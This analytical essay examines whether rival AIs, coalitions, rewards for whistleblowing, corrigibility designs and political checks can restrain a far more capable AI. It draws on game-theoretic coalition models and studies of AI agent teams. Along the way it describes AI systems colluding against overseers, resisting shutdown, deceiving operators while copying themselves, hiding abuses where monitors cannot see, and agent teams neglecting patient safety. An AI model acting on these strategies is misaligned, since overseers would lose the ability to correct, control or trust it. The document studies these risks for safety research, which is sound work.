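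Drexler would organise AI much as people organise a large company. Some systems would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in them. People would choose a plan after considering the criticisms. Specialised systems would then carry it out in small steps, while others monitored the budget, the schedule and compliance with the rules. Together the systems could do work far beyond human ability, but no single system would run the whole project.

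Many people expect rival AI systems to collude. For example, a system that reviews plans might approve a dangerous one because it had the same goal as the system that proposed it. Drexler replies that how easily systems can collude depends on the conditions, and that designers often have practical reasons to choose conditions that make collusion hard.

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Practical reason for the harder condition |
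|---|---|---|
| there are few systems | there are many | competing proposals give better answers |
| some can collude without the rest | one defector can ruin the plot | any critic can expose a bad answer |
| they have similar histories and aims | their histories and aims differ or conflict | proposers and critics have different jobs |
| any two can communicate | messages pass through a few limited channels | the parts depend less on one another |
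| they decide repeatedly and see what others did | each decision stands alone and they see little | an unchanging model gives steadier results |
| all of them know these facts | each knows little beyond its task | training can focus on the task |

Memory matters for the same reason as in Weingast's game, where citizens defended one another because they would meet again. A system that begins each task with no record of earlier ones cannot repay a partner for keeping quiet last time. In Drexler's scheme, people are like a ruler who stops his subjects from learning one another's intentions.

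A simple calculation shows why he wants a single defector to be enough. Suppose ten systems review a dangerous plan, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of joining a deception. If any one of them can expose the plan, the deception succeeds only when all ten join, which happens about 35 per cent of the time. With fifty reviewers, that falls to about 0.5 per cent. But if the plan needs approval from only six of the ten, the deception succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time.

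Giving every reviewer the power to raise an alarm can produce many false alarms. If ten reviewers each wrongly object to 5 per cent of good plans, and they err independently, at least one will object to about 40 per cent of good plans. People then have to investigate these objections or give up plans they want.

### Many systems or many copies

The calculation assumes that the reviewers decide independently, but copies of one model may not. If all ten would always make the same choice, the deception succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and adding more copies does not lower that rate. Different models can also share a weakness. If there is a 10 per cent chance that something common to their training would make them all collude, adding reviewers cannot bring the risk below 10 per cent. This is why Drexler asks for systems with different training, information and objectives.

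An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how similar agents can act alike without communicating. Nine agents with identical instructions had to choose between two resources, A and B, without seeing one another's choices. All of them had learned that A was working again. They could have completed eight jobs by dividing themselves between the two, but in each of the 24 runs of one version, all nine chose A and the group completed only six. Here the similarity made the group less effective, but it could let members of a conspiracy coordinate without communicating.

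Drexler's argument is strongest for systems that answer questions, including questions about what plan to follow. Designers can limit what such a system sees more easily than what an agent learns while working in the world for days. They may have less reason to limit what agents learn than he supposed, because agents that communicate freely can be very useful. Coding tools now come with teams of agents that share a task list and send one another messages.

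### A coalition of AIs

Hendrycks wants AIs to be able to cooperate, because he thinks they may have to defend people and one another against a power-seeking AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he calls this coalition an AI "Leviathan", after Hobbes, though he models it on the foragers who unite against a bully in Boehm's account. Many AIs, with help from people, would give up some of their power to a common body in return for protection. He wants developers to build the means for open cooperation early, because safety is hard to add later. The internet's designers neglected security, and decades of patches have not fully made up for it.

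Such a coalition fails against an AI stronger than all the others combined, so its value depends on how unequal the AIs are. Suppose the strengths of ten AIs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. The nine weaker ones have a combined strength of about 1.93 and can easily defeat the strongest. If the strengths are instead 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on down to 1/100, the nine have a combined strength of only about 0.55. Hendrycks adds that weapons may not reduce this inequality as they did among foragers, because an AI with few weak points may be hard to destroy.

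Hendrycks's proposal also conflicts with Drexler's. The channels that let AIs unite against a dangerous AI would also let them unite against people, which Hendrycks says would be catastrophic. He still thinks a group of AIs with different goals may be less risky than one powerful AI. To prevent collusion, he wants the AIs to keep needing people. He compares this with corals, which shelter algae and receive up to 90 per cent of the organic material the algae produce. But he concedes that people have little to offer advanced AIs, so developers would have to create the need artificially, and competition among AIs might eventually remove it.

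### What other proposals require

The science fiction writer David Brin wants AIs to hold one another accountable as individuals. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), an essay in Wired, he points out that people have long restrained the powerful by setting them against one another. Someone facing a clever lawyer, for example, can hire another. He proposes that AIs have separate, registered identities, so that rivals can expose misconduct and everyone knows which AI is responsible. For this to work, AIs must be unable to shed or duplicate their identities, and people must refuse to deal with unregistered AIs.

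Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose supervised markets in which AI agents trade with one another. These markets would be wholly or partly closed off from the rest of the economy, with audits and records of each agent's reputation. Somebody would have to guard the boundary, and the agents would have to find trading inside it more rewarding than getting around it.

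*The Digital Gorilla* places the checks mainly between AI and people, the state and enterprises. This approach depends less on AIs policing each other, but it needs a state that already divides power and protects civil liberties. The paper limits its argument to liberal democracies with market economies.

Any of these schemes would be easier to run if no one controlled most of the computing power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. This would help keep rival AIs closer in strength. It would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities, so it needs other protection against misuse.

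### When agents leave the checking to one another

Every scheme that relies on AIs as checks assumes that some of them will do the checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with no bad intentions may fail to do so. For each of five Anthropic models, the paper compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which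 would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agents' programs. The difference was about 35 points with two other models, and 5 or less with the remaining two. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's good behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

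The teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm when they noticed it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, though less in the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each programmer kept to its own part and nobody took charge of the whole.

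Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole program. This counts against relying on critics alone, although Drexler's critics would not all be copies of the system they were reviewing. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Naming a lead without written requirements helped with some models but not others. This remedy is awkward for decentralised control, because an agent that can change everything would also do the most damage if it failed or were corrupted.

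Agents have a harder task when they serve people who want different things. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in 77 scenarios, with up to five models in each of four settings. In one arrangement, a single agent acted for everybody. In another, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The table gives average results for two Anthropic models in three of the settings, as percentages of the best possible result.

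| What people shared | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for adding code to a project | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic's appointment calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the remaining setting, groups ordered food or booked restaurants and trips, and one person made a special request. A single agent honoured that request about twice as often as a team did.

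With a shared computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Having many systems may make a conspiracy harder, as Drexler expects, but it may also mean that fewer of them keep watch.

Separate agents sometimes did better, however. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from relatives, and to finish each booking before ending the call. The success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3. Clear procedures can apparently partly replace a central coordinator.

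Neither study tested deliberate collusion. The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* had a common task, and those in *Worse Together* served people with competing requests, but nobody offered them a joint gain from deceiving the people they worked for. Their mistakes are therefore no evidence that they conspired. Those mistakes are also poor evidence that AIs would be bad at conspiring, since a few instructions were enough to make the clinic teams work together well. Paliskara and colleagues mention that a swarm of agents hijacked a public wiki in 2026, so agents can do harm as a group outside the laboratory. To learn whether AI overseers would cover for one another, researchers would have to give them a reason to do so and count how often one reported the plot.

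### If the checking systems stop helping

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that if people need powerful AIs to restrain a superintelligent one, they are safe only as long as those AIs choose to help. This would be true even if every AI overseer were diligent. The AIs might join forces to disempower people, or each might independently stop working for them.

Suppose people have a combined strength of 8, a superintelligent AI has 9, and the AIs that help people have 4. People and their helpers can restrain the superintelligent AI because they have 12 between them, but if the helpers merely stand aside, people lose by 8 to 9. Stronger helpers would not solve the problem, because helpers with a strength of 10 could restrain the superintelligent AI without people's help but could also defeat people.

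Carlsmith argues that an AI has reason to take over only if its best chance of seizing power looks better to it than its best alternative. He thinks many arguments about AI risk overlook this comparison by assuming the AI could win easily, and he does not himself conclude that AIs would take over. He also thinks people may be able to avoid a single dominant AI because rival projects will have powerful AIs too, though this hope depends on the work of those other AIs.

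AIs with different aims could still have reason to side with one another, though some people argue that they would not. Suppose two AIs want the world's resources for unrelated purposes, and each expects to receive 5 per cent of them if it keeps working for people. If they seized everything and tossed a coin for it, each could expect 50 per cent on average, so both would prefer this. They would refuse only if their aims were directly opposed, so that each would lose as much from the other's victory as it would gain from its own. The coin toss would then be worth nothing on average to either of them, so each would prefer its 5 per cent.

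Designers can give one system the job of finding faults in another, but they can't be sure that the other's failure will become its goal. Distrust between the systems may help people more than rivalry. If two AIs agreed to settle a conflict by coin toss, the loser could refuse to accept the result, and no higher authority could enforce it. The captains in Myerson's model have a similar worry that their leader could keep all the revenue once he has won.

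### Paying for reports

People can also reward AIs that expose a plot. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), Carlsmith suggests paying an AI, or promising it an amnesty, if it reports collusion and supplies evidence that people can check. Requiring evidence protects people from rewarding invented accusations. If one report is enough to defeat a plot, each AI involved has to account for the chance that another will report it for the reward.

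The size of the reward depends on how likely the plot is to succeed and how far the AI trusts the offer. Let *V* be what a successful plot is worth to the AI, *p* its chance of success, *R* the reward for reporting it, and *c* the chance that people will really pay. If a failed plot or a broken promise brings the AI nothing, it does better to report when

*c* × *R* > *p* × *V*.

If *V* is 100 and *p* is 10 per cent, a reward worth just over 10 is enough for an AI that fully trusts the offer. An AI that thinks people will deliver the reward only half the time needs one worth more than 20.

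AIs have some reason to doubt such offers, because researchers often deceive them in tests, sometimes with false offers of this kind. Carlsmith proposes that developers set up a communication channel in which they never lie. He also notes that a rival coalition of AIs could make a better offer, which would start a bidding war. An AI that wants only modest resources would be easier to win over, since people could give it nearly everything it wanted and still keep most of the world.

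People can also make a plot less likely to succeed. They start with most of the world's infrastructure, and they can use weaker AIs they have more reason to trust. They can have some of the overseers' work reviewed, restrict messages between the overseers and the AI they oversee, and plant outputs they know are bad to test whether the overseers report them. Carlsmith finds such measures most promising for AIs not far beyond human ability. He thinks relying on untrusted overseers would be very risky with superintelligent AIs, because such AIs might find ways to collude that no person would think of.

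Rewards also become less useful, because a stronger AI has a better chance of taking what it wants. If the plot's chance of success rises to 90 per cent and the AI still expects people to hand over the reward only half the time, the reward has to be worth more than 180, which is more than the AI would get from a plot that was certain to succeed.

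## The view that a large enough gap defeats every outside check

Coalitions, agreed limits, strikes, divided government and rival AIs can control a strong agent only if the weak keep some advantage that it can't get around. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that people would have no such advantage over an agent far more capable than they are. If so, people would be safe from it only if its own aims were good for them. If its aims weren't, people could protect themselves only before anyone built it.

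### Why almost any goal gives a reason to resist

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that there is no good reason to expect a very intelligent machine to also be wise and kind, though people tend to expect it. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. This skill can serve nearly any end, so a superintelligent machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi.

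That harmless-sounding goal gives the machine reasons to stay switched on, to keep its goal, and to acquire more computers, energy and materials. It calculates nothing while it is off, and it would produce fewer digits if people reprogrammed it to do something else. The machine could therefore resist people without hating them or valuing its own life. Almost any other goal would provide the same reasons, and Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.

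It may even cooperate for years. It will help people if that brings it more digits, but according to Bostrom it would turn on them as soon as it expected to get more by destroying them. We therefore can't tell much about what it would do later from its good behaviour while it is weak.

Bostrom mentions some qualifications. If rivals of similar power already hold the available resources, an agent may gain nothing by trying to take them. An agent might also make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. But both qualifications depend on other agents being strong enough to resist the agent or having something it wants. They help people less as the capability gap grows, unless other AIs are just as powerful.

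### Limiting what an AI can do

In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides solutions to the control problem into limiting what an AI can do and choosing what it wants. The first corresponds to control and the second to alignment. *Superintelligence 13*, reading-group notes on the book, lists the main ways of limiting an AI. The table adds a weakness each would have against a much more capable AI.

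| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | People cut the AI off from the outside world as far as they can | It has to communicate with somebody to be useful |
| Incentives | People make cooperation pay better than resistance | They must still be able to withhold the reward |
| Stunting | People limit its abilities or information | It may infer a great deal from very little |
| Tripwires | People test it secretly and shut it down if it crosses a line | It may recognise the test |

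The notes suggest that most of these methods only delay the problem, because a less careful developer may build an unrestricted AI that overtakes the restricted one. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to find a better solution. According to a summary published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom thinks people must have either kind of solution in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too strong for them to impose one.

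The reviewer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to simpler measures, such as shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. This would probably work against an AI that had not prepared for it. But a shutdown is easy to foresee, so an AI with a reason to stay on has a reason to prepare for one, perhaps by keeping its operators convinced that nothing is wrong while it copies itself elsewhere.

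### How an AI could take everything

Gans makes part of this argument precise with the economic model in which the stronger take whatever the weaker hold. In that model, an AI that is stronger than each person and can always use more resources ends up with everything.

Gans also considers an AI that begins with no power and can grow stronger only by spending resources it has already acquired. Suppose ten people, ranked from weakest to strongest, hold 10 units each, and the AI gets the first person's 10 units through persuasion or trade. Becoming stronger than the second person takes 1 unit, becoming stronger than the third takes 2 more, and so on up to 9 for the tenth. Each step gains the AI 10 units and uses fewer than 10, so it continues until it has taken all 100, having spent 45.

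If the number of units needed doubles at each step instead, the AI uses 1, 2, 4 and 8 units to overtake the second, third, fourth and fifth person. Overtaking the sixth would take 16 units and bring in only 10, so the AI stops and leaves the five strongest people alone. Whether it takes everything therefore depends on how quickly power becomes harder to gain, which Gans's model does not establish for the real world.

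The model's ban on coalitions, which some related models drop, also affects the result. If the ten people, with strengths from 1 to 10, could combine them, their total strength would be 55, and they could stop the AI at every step, even after it had become slightly stronger than the strongest of them.

### Why an AI might refuse to build a stronger one

Gans's main conclusion is more optimistic. An AI with the goal of making paperclips may need help to become more powerful, and the obvious helper is another AI that specialises in gaining power. But the helper would become stronger than the paperclip AI and could take its resources, so the paperclip AI would face the same control problem as people do. It can make some paperclips with the resources it gets by trading, but none if the helper takes all its resources, so it leaves the helper switched off.

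It can safely switch on AIs that specialise in research, since these do not become powerful. The research AIs will not switch on a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason. All of them therefore remain too weak to take anything by force, and people lose nothing by dealing with them.

This result rests on two assumptions:

1. An AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals.
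2. Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

Gans defends the first by comparing AIs to people, who usually do mental work better when they divide it among specialists. But an AI may not need a separate specialist with its own goals. Bostrom thinks advanced software agents might download skills or make exact copies of themselves. If an AI can add a skill and keep its old goal, it creates no new agent that could steal from it. Gans recognises this possibility but says the paper cannot settle it, and accepts that the danger returns if a single AI can improve itself and keep its goals.

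The AI might also give its helper the goal of collecting resources and handing them over. Gans doubts that this would work, because the helper, like the AI that keeps recounting its paperclips, would never be sure it had finished and would keep gathering power. But an AI that knew how to give its helper exactly the right goal would have no reason to leave the helper switched off, so the safeguard lasts only as long as AIs cannot solve the alignment problem for the AIs they build.

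### Six tests of a superintelligent governor

Rost approaches the gap through political theory. Rost imagines that people give a superintelligent AI a limited public task, such as checking whether countries are keeping a treaty. The people can override or dissolve the AI's role, and they regularly decide whether to renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so any remaining problems cannot be due to bad intentions.

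Rost applies six tests to this arrangement, after trying each on a human institution or on a simple program that people use.

| Test | What people must be able to do | Existing example | Result with a superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Accept its authority as justified | Software that advises judges on sentences | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Make it explain itself and impose penalties | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
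| Corrigibility | Correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Contest what it does | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Keep it to tasks that lower levels cannot do | The EU's yellow cards | Fails, but better design may help |
| Resilience | Cope if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design may help |

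The AI fails the test of resilience because everyone relies on one system. Rost suggests that several AIs checking one another could help, which is close to what Drexler and Hendrycks want. The AI fails the test of subsidiarity because its task keeps growing. Legislatures give it more to do when they see that it does well, people approve its emergency interventions afterwards, and few tasks have clear boundaries. An independent body that rules on the limits of the AI's authority might slow this growth.

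Legitimacy is harder to repair. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, if they were warned of its limitations. Its developer kept the method secret, but experts could have understood it if it had been published. A superintelligent AI might publish everything and still reason in ways no human could follow. People could not then judge whether its reasons were good, and theories that require the powerful to justify themselves to the public offer no substitute for that judgment.

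### Why the checks fail together

Rost's comparison with central banks explains why adding more checks might not help. A central bank publishes its decisions, its officials answer questions from legislators, and politicians can replace its leaders. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. If the published minutes are vague, legislators can still ask hard questions, and if the answers are evasive, they can see that inflation is too high and choose somebody else.

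All three checks are of little use against a superintelligent AI unless people can judge what it is doing. They have to understand the records, tell a good answer from a bad one, and recognise when the AI deserves a penalty, and they must also be able to impose that penalty.

Suppose each of three checks catches 80 per cent of the abuses that overseers can understand, and none of the others. If the overseers understand everything, and the checks fail independently, all three miss an abuse only 0.8 per cent of the time. If the overseers understand only half of what the agent does, the checks miss just over 50 per cent of abuses. A fourth check would make almost no difference, because the overseers still would not understand the other half.

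Rost classes accountability as a technical problem because better tools for interpreting AI might restore people's ability to judge it, but also says this label may understate the problem. If the tools were themselves AIs that people could not judge, they would only shift the difficulty from judging the original AI to judging the tools.

### Why a kind master is still a master

Non-domination, the other test that Rost thinks requires new theory, comes from Pettit's definition of freedom. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) holds that people are free to do something only if nobody has the power to stop them at will. He gives the example of a doorkeeper who can shut a door whenever he likes. If he never shuts it, most people would call the door open, but they still go through only because he lets them. Similarly, a slave with a kindly master may do much as he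 wishes, but he is not free because he depends on the master's continued goodwill.

Pettit suggests a practical test of freedom, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without having reason to fear or flatter anyone because of that person's power.

On the republican view, the aim is to make a master "less of a master", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* puts it, and making him nicer does not achieve that. Control would achieve it by reducing his power. Alignment would improve only his character, so if the capability gap rules out control, even perfect alignment leaves people unfree.

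*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that a superintelligent AI would be too far ahead of people for any outside check to work. Citizens can ultimately overthrow their government, but they could not overthrow a superintelligence, so they would live like the pets of a kind owner. Sparrow thinks people who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously have strong reason to halt research that might lead to it.

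In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that the same argument would give people a reason to hope that there is no God, however good, since they could not overthrow God either. He also imagines a rich and decadent future humanity deciding to attack every advanced alien civilisation. A friendly AI could stop the attack if it dominated people, but not if it could never act against human wishes. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible, short of being free to commit an atrocity that nobody could stop. Parents have this kind of power over their children, and few people think they should give it up.

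Luck may be right that freedom is not always worth more than everything else. But people would have to know that a master was the right kind before accepting him, and Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be. Other adults can judge how parents behave and sometimes intervene, and children grow up, but people under a superintelligence might have nobody to intervene for them and no prospect of catching up.

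### A button the AI would accept

If people cannot force a superintelligent AI to accept correction, they might try to build one that accepts it willingly. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes how such a "corrigible" AI would behave. It would accept correction and shutdown, and preferably help its programmers with both. It would not deceive or manipulate them. It would repair any safety measure that broke, or at least tell them about the problem, and any new AI it built would also be corrigible.

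They study a small version of the problem, in which an AI has a shutdown button and receives some value for shutting down when people press it. Suppose the AI expects a value of 100 from finishing its work, and there is a 40 per cent chance that people will press the button. The AI can lower that chance to 10 per cent by deceiving them or raise it to 90 per cent by frightening them. The effort of doing either reduces the value of its work to 95. The table shows the AI's expected result in each case.

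| Value of shutting down | Leaves people alone | Deceives them | Frightens them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 180 | 132 | 103.5 | 171.5 |

If shutting down is worth less to the AI than continuing to run, it does best by preventing shutdown. If shutting down is worth more, it does best by behaving so badly that people press the shutdown button. If the two are worth the same, it leaves people alone because it gains nothing by influencing their choice.

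But an indifferent AI has no reason to maintain the button. Suppose the button breaks, and repairing it would use up 1 unit of the AI's work. The AI expects 100 if it does nothing and 99.4 if it repairs the button, so it leaves the button broken. Similarly, it might build a new AI without a button if that took less work than including one. In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

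Programmers could instead penalise the AI for deceiving them. Soares and colleagues object that an AI with a reason to deceive people would then look for deceptions that the penalty did not cover. They think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but can't, because a system more intelligent than its creators may find a way that they missed. They therefore disagree with Drexler and others who hope to get useful work from untrusted AIs.

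More fundamentally, a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept limits it could break. Rost considers three reasons it might. It might want to accept them, but then people would have to solve the alignment problem first. Its design might make escape impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for an AI that capable. Or it might not be capable enough to escape, but then it would not be the superintelligence people were worried about.

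Rost also allows that an AI might conclude on its own that it should accept correction, because it needs people's trust. Roman dictators gave up power in a similar way. The Senate could give one man great power in an emergency for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But he cared what the people around him thought, and they could punish him if he stayed in power. An AI that no longer needed anyone's trust would have neither of these reasons to accept correction.

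### Gaps that differ in size and kind

All these arguments are about very large gaps, and real gaps may be smaller or confined to certain tasks. Rost does not draw a sharp line between ordinary and radical gaps, but counts a gap as radical once overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough for the usual checks to work. The checks therefore fail partly by definition, which leaves open whether a particular AI would be that far ahead.

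Rost answers a related objection, that tests taken from democratic theory were bound to reject a superintelligent ruler, by arguing that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks largely passing the test of accountability. This fairly answers the charge that the tests reject everything, but it does not show that any AI will reach the radical gap.

In the example with three checks, overseers who understand 90 per cent of what the agent does miss about 11 per cent of abuses, which is much worse than 0.8 per cent but far from total failure. People also do not need to follow an agent's reasoning if they can judge its results. Somebody who could never find the factors of a large number can check them by multiplying. Rost suggests restricting AI to areas where people can assess outcomes. Researchers have begun to test how well weaker overseers can judge stronger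 systems.

The gap may also be wider for some of an AI's abilities than for others. Bostrom allows that even a superintelligent agent might not be fully rational in every domain. And if AIs become more powerful gradually, as in Gans's second model, people will have some time when they can still correct one. They may fail to use it, particularly if an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave.

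However, the figure of 11 per cent assumes that abuses are spread evenly across the agent's work. An agent that wants to avoid detection will concentrate them in the tenth that people don't understand, where the checks catch nothing. A small gap in the wrong place can therefore be as dangerous as a large one. For example, an AI that was better than people only at breaking into computers might use that skill to disable the monitors on all its other work.

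## Whether a coalition of the weak stays together

Several weak agents who could together beat a strong one may still fail because they do not stay together. They may turn on one another, or each may leave the fighting to the rest. Hobbes expected allies to start quarrelling as soon as they had defeated their common enemy. Gans avoided the problem by leaving coalitions out of his model, but other economists have studied when they last.

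### When members can expel one another

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, model a society that has no institutions to enforce agreements. Every agent has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power. The coalition that ends up ruling divides a fixed prize, and its stronger members get more of it. Two rules determine which coalition that is:

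1. A group can expel the others from the current coalition if it holds more than half of that coalition's power.
2. A coalition lasts only if it contains no smaller group that could expel the rest and would itself last.

Expelled agents cannot come back. If several lasting coalitions could take over, the one with the least power takes over, because an agent gets a larger share when its partners are weaker.

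The second rule refers to itself, so the smallest groups are the easiest place to start. An agent on its own lasts. A pair lasts only if its members are exactly equal, because otherwise the stronger one holds more than half of the pair's power and expels the other. Three unequal agents last if none of them holds more than half of their combined power. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to take part.

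Suppose four agents have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. Together they have 22, so a group needs more than 11 to expel the others.

| Possible coalition | Power | Could it take over? | Would it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 alone | 10 | no | yes |
| 10 and one other | 13 to 15 | yes | no, 10 would expel its partner |
| 10 and two others | 17 to 19 | yes | no, 10 would expel both |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | yes | yes |
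| All four | 22 | already in place | no, the other three would expel 10 |

The three weaker agents therefore expel the strongest. It can't rule alone, but it is strong enough that joining it is too risky for any of them. If it had 13 instead of 10, it would outweigh the other three combined and rule alone.

Weaker agents do not always manage to unite against a stronger one. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider four agents with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10. The three weakest hold 13 of the 23 units of power and could expel the strongest, but the agent with 7 would then hold more than half of the remaining power and expel the other two. Those two foresee this and refuse to join. The agents with 4, 7 and 10 instead form a lasting coalition and expel the weakest. A coalition against a strong agent therefore needs some balance of power among its own members as well as a majority.

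### Keeping the strong agent in

The same model allows for a coalition that limits the strong agent without expelling it, which is closer to what people usually mean by control. Suppose that in the earlier case, with a strong agent of strength 7, the four weak agents have about 2 each but no two are exactly equal. Together the four have about 8 of the total 15 and could expel the strong agent. Afterwards, however, three of them would expel the strongest of the four, because they would rather share with weaker partners. That agent therefore refuses to join the attack, and the remaining three have only about 6, which is too little to expel the strong agent.

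The strong agent cannot expel anyone either. With 7 of the 15, it has just under half the power, and any weak agents that helped it would then be at its mercy. So all five stay, and if they share the prize in proportion to power, the strong agent gets 47 per cent. But if one of the weak agents dies, the strong agent has 7 against 6 and rules alone.

Acemoglu and colleagues interpret Stalin's Politburo, the highest ruling body of the Soviet Union, in this way. In their example, Stalin has a power of 20 and four colleagues have 3, 4, 5 and 10. These five form a lasting coalition, but Stalin can rule alone if any of the others dies. After two members killed themselves in the late 1930s, the regime executed eleven current or former members in less than a year. When Stalin died in 1953, Lavrenty Beria became the most powerful man in the country. His colleagues overthrew him within four months,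 much as the agents with 3, 4 and 5 expel the one with 10.

Nobody measured these men's power beforehand, and Acemoglu and colleagues chose the numbers as an illustration, so the fit does not test the model. But they prove that the fragility is general. Under majority rule, adding or removing a single member always makes a lasting coalition unstable.

### Why ten would shrink to seven

A drawback of balance among the weak is that a large coalition of near-equals tends to expel some of its own members. If any larger group of them is stronger than any smaller one, a coalition of three lasts. A coalition of four, five or six does not, because three of its members can hold more than half of its power and expel the rest. In a coalition of seven, three members are too few to expel the rest, and a group of four, five or six would not last after taking over, so all seven stay. The next sizes that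 last are 15 and 31, each one more than twice the size before it.

A group of ten nearly equal agents would therefore shrink to seven by removing the three strongest, even if those three were barely stronger than the others and had threatened nobody. Anyone invited to join a coalition against a strong agent would have reason to ask who would be removed next.

The economist Gordon Tullock wrote that a junta "characteristically shrinks to one man" (quoted in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008, *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*). In an earlier model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, the shrinking can stop at three or seven members. But that model keeps each agent's power fixed, and winners often use what they have won to become stronger. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (Jandoc, 2016) lets an agent's power grow with its share of the prize and finds that in some cases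 coalitions can no longer be relied on to last.

Boehm's foragers are evidence on the other side. Whole bands of several dozen people unite against a bully without then reducing themselves to 15 or 31. There are at least three possible reasons, and each points to an assumption that may not hold outside the model:

- The prize is fixed. A band that drives out a good hunter loses the meat he would have brought home, so the others may end up with less.
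- The game is played to a finish. Foragers live together for years and can punish treachery later, as the citizens do in Weingast's repeated game.
- Expelled agents never return. If ten agents of strength 1 are holding off an outsider of strength 8, they cannot afford to become seven.

The last reason suggests that a coalition may be safest from its own members while the strong agent is still dangerous.

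### Who gains from binding promises

If the ten near-equals could make binding promises, they could agree never to expel one another, and all ten would stay. But the strong agent could make promises too. In the example with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the weakest agent gets a quarter of the prize if it rules with 4 and 5 and the three share in proportion to power. The strongest could offer it 30 per cent and keep 70. Together they have 13 of the 22 units of power, enough to take over. The weakest agent refuses this offer only because the strongest could expel it afterwards, which a binding promise would prevent.

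Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021), in *Too Big to Prevail*, tested this with 240 participants at Wuhan University. In each group of four, one strong player had 7 or 9 votes and three weak players had 4 each. A coalition needed more than half the votes to win a prize. The strong player therefore needed one partner, while the weak players could win without the strong one only if all three united.

In some sessions the players agreed on a coalition and a binding division of the prize at the same time. In others they formed the coalition first, and members with more than two-thirds of its votes could then decide the division. In a coalition with one weak player, a strong player with 7 of the 11 votes still needed the partner's consent, but one with 9 of the 13 votes could take the whole prize. The table gives the percentage of winning coalitions that consisted of the strong player and one weak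 player.

| When players divided the prize | Strong player has 7 votes | Strong player has 9 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Together with forming the coalition | 86.4 | 94.5 |
| Afterwards | 89.1 | 37.0 |
| Afterwards, but with messages beforehand | 90.7 | 35.4 |

Without a binding agreement, the two extra votes made the strong player worse off. With 9 votes, its average share of the prize was about 64 per cent under a binding agreement, but 32 per cent when the players divided the prize afterwards. The three weak players united in about half of the cases without a binding agreement.

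Messages did not restore the weak players' trust, and they were right to be suspicious. Strong players with 9 votes who named a division in their messages asked for 49 per cent on average, but once in the coalition they proposed to keep 70 per cent. Communication helped Myerson's captains because they could punish their leader together, but a weak player who had joined the strong one had nobody left to help punish it.

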